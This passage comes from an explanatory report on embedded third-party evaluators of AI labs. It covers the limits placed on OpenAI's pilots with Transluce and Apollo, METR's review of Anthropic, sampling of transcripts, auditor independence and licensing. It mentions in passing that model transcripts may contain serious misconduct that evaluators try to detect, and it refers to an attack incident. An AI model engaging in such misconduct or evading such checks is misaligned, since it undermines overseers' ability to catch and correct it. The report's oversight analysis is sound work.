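The descriptions of OpenAI's four projects come partly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Few results could be available by the end of 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as the start of its six-week pilot, so it should end in January, and Apollo's four-month pilot will end in March 2027 at the earliest.

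By then METR had finished one substantial review at Anthropic, which began before the pledge and is separate from it. METR drew on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data, and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The finding was still awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

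OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no truly independent investigation would give OpenAI the final say on so much of it.

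Restrictions on interviews may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

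Employees may still be wary of talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and evaluators learn little from people who are afraid. An interview is probably how an evaluator would learn about something like the responders' decision after the June alert.

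The choice of records matters as much as the choice of people. Suppose 1 in 500 of a company's transcripts contains serious misconduct. If the assessor draws 3,000 at random, about 6 will contain it, and the chance that none will is about 0.25%. If the company instead supplies 3,000 transcripts from tests that went well, the assessor may find no misconduct and be unable to tell the company from one that has none. Apollo's access includes behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged, but Apollo also needs a random sample of the unflagged records.

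OpenAI's agreements do let assessors describe such limits. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions of its work. Readers can then discount findings based on a narrow selection, which they couldn't do with the old Gujarat audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems a fair verdict on the terms, and the reports will show how much the restrictions mattered.

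### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's November report on similar grounds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that revealing exactly what had sped up the company's research could help others go faster too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

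The worry has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce will. They can also publish their conclusions without the secret details behind them, as the researchers who studied IRS audits did, and give the full findings to someone with authority to act. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, though a government body would be more independent. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend on security grounds alone, because it covers conclusions as well as technical details, and outsiders know least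 about those models.

For companies of this size, cost is a smaller obstacle than deciding who should pay. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, but the companies give it access and free use of their models.

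An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that, when they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, but they stood by their findings. Their concern resembles that of an auditor who wants to keep a client. A legal right of access, such as the one in Illinois, would reduce this concern.

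There are also few people who can do the work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Apollo's project at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two years of one person's work. Capacity is growing quickly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and the evaluation start-up Vals AI grew from 8 employees to about 30 within the year.

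Large consulting firms have more staff but also more conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out holding equity in the company under evaluation. By McDermott's account of SB 315, Accenture might not qualify as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois. A strict test of independence further reduces the number of eligible auditors, which is already too low, at least until new firms appear.

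Governments could enlarge the pool of evaluators by licensing them. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes "independent verification organizations" that a government would authorise to test AI companies. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes the idea, and California has enacted two laws that create a framework for such organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence that the state can withdraw gives an evaluator a reason not to be lenient, but only if someone re-checks its work. Companies may also still choose the most lenient evaluator if they are free to pick any licensed one.

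More evaluators won't help much with questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluations widen from one model to many agents working together. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, acknowledged that the field lacks good ways to understand what such groups are doing. Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted standards from January 2028, but Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that no such standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.
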